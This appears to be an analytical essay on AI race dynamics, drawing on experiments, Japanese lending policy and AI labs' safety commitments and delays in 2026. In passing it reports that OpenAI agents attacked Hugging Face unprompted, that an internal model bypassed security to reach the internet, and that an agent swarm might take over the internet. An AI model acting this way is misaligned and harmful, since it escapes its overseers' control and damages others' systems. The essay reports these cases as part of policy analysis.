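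From the fifth round on, a race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company in front won 100 points, or each company received 50 if they tied. A winner or tied company could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

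The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. After seeing these results, the researchers added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Unsafe play differed significantly between that treatment and the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the test statistics and the fitted model indicate less.

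The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weak and comes from exploratory analysis. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each additional step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the participant's first choice. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

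There is better evidence that people copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is still a correlation, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race. If the effect is real, it resembles the earlier case in which rivals speed up hazardous work to match a leader, which favours restraint.

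#### What the payoffs encouraged

The rules may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both companies always choose Safe. Each then earns 59 points, including half the prize. If one chose Unsafe once, it would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, and its expected earnings would be about 99 points.

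The rules also gave participants who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied company could suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff for Unsafe development at no risk.

Participants knew the prize, the gain in speed and the formula for the risk, and could see their rival's progress. AI labs know none of these things with much precision. In the experiment, a setback also harmed only the company that suffered it. The results can therefore show how people respond to a rival under these incentives, but not whether labs face similar ones. They are only a modest reason to doubt Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a lab racing to catch up endangers nobody.

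### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-company race, with each model controlling both companies. They treat all their findings as exploratory. Over the first five rounds, the shares of Unsafe choices were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
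| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of human choices, was a weak predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Human play was also more varied. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns, people produced all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three.

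The models did not respond consistently to falling behind either. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). This may be because choosing Unsafe had put the leading companies ahead. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position.

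The wording of the prompt often affected choices more than the state of the race did. In the models tested for this, changing the executive's described attitude from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI company's own model might therefore play very differently depending on how someone describes the company to it, so such simulations are a poor guide to what the company would do.

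It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent. Without similar checks on the seven, a low rate of Unsafe choices could reflect either caution or a failure to keep track of the race.

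## Observed cases: Japan's public lenders and safety-motivated AI labs

Japan's public lenders and today's AI labs are cases in which organizations with broad aims had to decide whether to lead. Economists can run the same laboratory market hundreds of times, but governments and companies each have only one history, which seldom shows what would have happened if someone else had gone first.

### Japan's public lenders

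Japanese governments have twice changed their policy on the role of public lenders. Haraguchi and Matsumura recount that state-owned institutions such as the Development Bank of Japan played a leading role from 1945 to the 1970s. Many people believed that their loans encouraged private banks to lend. Junichiro Koizumi's cabinet, in office from April 2001 to September 2006, declared that public lenders should play a secondary role to private lenders, and the government scaled back the public ones. New public institutions later took the leading role, several of them set up to revive struggling companies. In 2011 the Nikkei newspaper called this "Kiko capitalism", or state-institution capitalism.

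Haraguchi and Matsumura suggest that both policies may have been reasonable. In their pricing model, public leadership becomes more likely as foreign ownership of private firms falls, and foreign banks were withdrawing from Japan. But the dates fit this explanation poorly, since four of the six withdrawals they list came between 2012 and 2017, after the Nikkei had described the return of public leadership. The government also founded one of the new institutions, the Industrial Revitalization Corporation, in 2003, while Koizumi was still in office.

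The case shows that government policy can change which lenders lead and which follow, but it doesn't show which order was better. Haraguchi and Matsumura do not compare how well the economy did under each policy, and monetary easing changed the lending market at the same time. The public lenders also led in the sense of dominating the market, whereas leading in the models means moving first.

### What the labs promised

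OpenAI published a charter in 2018, while it was still a non-profit. In it, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also feared that the late stages of development would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

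A lab that kept this promise would be an extreme kind of follower, like the idle public firm in Pal's model. That firm can still restrain its rival because it could start producing at any time, but a lab that stopped developing AI would soon lose that ability as other labs advanced. OpenAI also decides for itself whether another project is safe enough and close enough to qualify, and there is no public record of it using the clause.

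Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, its *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable systems, so a lab that wants to study them has to build such systems. Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also makes an argument based on influence, which he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways he expects it to work: other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, rivals have to match responsible practices because these attract talented people, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

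The two arguments call for different kinds of leadership. A lab must build advanced systems to do research on them, but it doesn't necessarily have to sell them. Its influence over rivals depends on its visibility to recruits, customers and governments. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

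Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same concessions. He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, induces others to race on both, and that a lab in second place, or level with the leader, could still set the example. He also thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to make the exchange worthwhile.

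Both men assume that rivals match a leader's safety work and its hazardous development. They disagree about how strongly rivals respond to each and how much safety a company can achieve through careful work.

### Models that labs held back

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after two researchers had published a replica in August.

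Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and set off a public race anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

A more recent case involves Mythos, a class of Anthropic models that are unusually good at exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account. Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Until then, it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but that many companies secured their systems before such models became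 widely available.

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, so defenders with early access had up to eight months to prepare before a Chinese rival came close. A lab that followed the frontier could not have given them this time, because it would not have had the capability before its rivals. This is the clearest benefit of leading among these cases. However, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, and Amodei does not quantify how much early access improved security. Rivals might also have taken longer to reach this level if Anthropic had not reached it first.

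A lab can also hold back a model's release without holding back development, because it can use the unreleased model to build the next one. If AI systems can cause harm inside the lab, delaying the release does not remove that danger.

### Whether rivals copied safety measures

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Other labs later published frameworks of a similar kind:

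| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |

Rivals did follow, but Anthropic was not the only influence on them. A non-profit evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit. Government pressure explains these dates at least as well as competition over safety does.

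The dates also don't show how strict the frameworks are. A company can copy the form of a commitment without restricting its own conduct. If the main danger comes from the least careful developer, 17 months is a long time to wait for one company to publish a framework.

Amodei's evidence for the effect on rivals comes mostly from what he has seen in recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates may name a practice only because it helps them get hired at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. Amodei's account also supports his own strategy, and he does not say which companies changed what.

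### Whether a lead speeds rivals up

The case against leading depends on how quickly a leader's advances spread. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, another reasoning model.

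According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI's o1 helped rivals just by showing that its approach worked. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model compute for longer would improve its answers, but no one knew whether this would work on a large scale. After o1, rivals could concentrate their efforts on this approach.

Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

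These examples show that rivals catch up quickly, but not how much the leader sped them up. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model at about the same time without o1. Distillation is the strongest evidence that a leader speeds up a follower, because the follower uses the leader's own output. But the number of exchanges with the leader's model does not show how many months of work the follower saved.

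Arbel and Tokson also discuss technologies that have stayed exclusive for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing knowledge that is hard to copy. A similar advantage in computing power could protect an AI lab's lead for a while. A lab could also widen its lead if its AI systems became good enough at improving themselves, though Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would grow fast enough to last.

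Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the most capable models. A lag that short weakens the case for leading, because the leader has little time to set standards or to pause. It also weakens the case for staying back, because if one lab refrains from building something, another may soon build it.

### A pause that depends on a lead

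In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

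Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the new policy some support, because in the model only a lab that is ahead can lower the risk by slowing down. In a critical post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety. In the model, a lab with so short a lead could not delay the frontier by even a month if its rival kept racing.

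Gan's model supports the critics because, in it, every lab's development adds danger and one lab's restraint helps even without a lead. Amodei makes a similar assumption when he argues for regulation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports his argument that a single company breaking the rules could endanger the public. If so, a lab without a lead could still reduce the danger by pausing its work. Anthropic could reply that its share of the danger is small and that the influence it would lose by falling behind matters more. But that would be a judgment about its own carefulness, and outsiders need to be able to check it.

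After the change, Anthropic's policy commits it to pause only if it is well ahead. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if a careful rival gets close to AGI before it does. Neither commitment requires a company to slow down when the two are level, although that is when the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model most need each other's cooperation.

### The call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

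He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that current models are advanced enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he was claiming that safety research could now raise the threshold faster, which makes waiting more worthwhile.

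Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the labs a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Amodei reported that by November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry.

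This was much faster than the spread of safety frameworks, and it is the best recent example of a rival matching Anthropic. But OpenAI had its own reasons. Its agents had carried out the attack, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned days before Amodei's essay that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his warning and complaints from Anthropic's staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

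A lab can also make a voluntary pledge while resisting binding rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Calvin raised a similar concern about Anthropic, which had shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei argued instead that federal rules should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

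OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The timing therefore depended more on a failure inside OpenAI than on Anthropic's example.

The US government had meanwhile rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we can't pause" because China would not. Amodei also opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But he argues that democracies can combine a slower pace with controls on chip exports to China.

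### Two lists of evidence

In October, Calvin and Amodei argued publicly over whether Anthropic behaves as its strategy implies. Calvin's objections included the company's chip-design team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. He also quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said had made AI safer at a large cost to Anthropic. The company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had held back Mythos, argued for government power to block model releases, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes his answer to Calvin's points: the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business, but Anthropic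 could have handled some of the other matters better.

Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly and does not think they were schemes, but he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, is more sceptical of the company's motives. He argues that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

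Both lists can be accurate. A company that follows Amodei's strategy has to compete hard to stay at the frontier and also make visible sacrifices for safety, so evidence that Anthropic does both cannot show whether the strategy works. Judging that requires looking at Anthropic's rivals, which did not copy two of the measures on Amodei's own list.

One is a set of bioweapons safeguards so strict that they also block legitimate research. Amodei says competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser rules. The other is the ban on sales to companies under Chinese control, which no other frontier company has adopted, as far as Amodei knows.

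Rivals thus matched Anthropic on publishing a framework and admitting evaluators, which drive away few customers, but not on these two measures, which reduce sales. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is how profit-seeking firms would be expected to behave. The cases suggest that a leader's example may influence rivals least where safety is most expensive.

### A six-week delay and its aftermath

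On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. He said the delay was not a response to any incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic was using the time to improve alignment and security, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

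Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

By a rough calculation, a 14-day wait would set a lab back by less than a week. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If the company used no AI in that research for 14 days, it would do the work that normally takes 14/1.9, or about 7.4, days, and so lose about 6.6 days. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could still use older models. By the same reasoning, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would set the lab back by at most about four to six weeks.

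The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to doubt that the announcement showed much restraint. No one outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and its commercial releases continued. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though the blogger notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

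The prospectus supports Anthropic on one point. A false statement in it could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, as the blogger accepts. Whether it was long enough to matter is harder to judge, and competition continued in the meantime:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
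| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses the training delay |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By late November | OpenAI releases Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay and the 14-day wait |

Google and Meta also released new models in the autumn. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz warned that stronger competition from them could make pacing harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer be the only companies whose cooperation mattered.

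Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours by proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems should become. Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. Anthropic's restraint may have made it easier for OpenAI to call for rules, but there is no sign yet that it changed OpenAI's training schedule.

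In November, OpenAI took a different step that may matter more for cooperation. It published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using such figures to measure the pace of progress, according to *AI #196*, Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. The figures were for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down when labs can race in secret, so disclosing figures like these could help sustain it, provided outsiders can verify them.

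Evaluators can also give outsiders grounds to challenge a lab's judgment. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

### A world without Anthropic

Amodei's case for leading is that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. No one can observe that alternative. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have strengthened safety work, sped up development, or both. OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor, but Google, Meta and the Chinese labs would still have been racing.

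Some of the company's critics accept part of its claim. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its models are better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use, but still considers the strategy deeply flawed. Deciding between these views would require comparing the value of those improvements with the danger from any additional speed, and no one has measured either.

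Internal records at OpenAI or Google might show whether either company adopted a safety measure because Anthropic had it, or moved a release forward because Anthropic was ahead. If independent evaluators recorded when each company actually started training, outsiders could at least see whether rivals slowed down, carried on or sped up during Anthropic's current delay.
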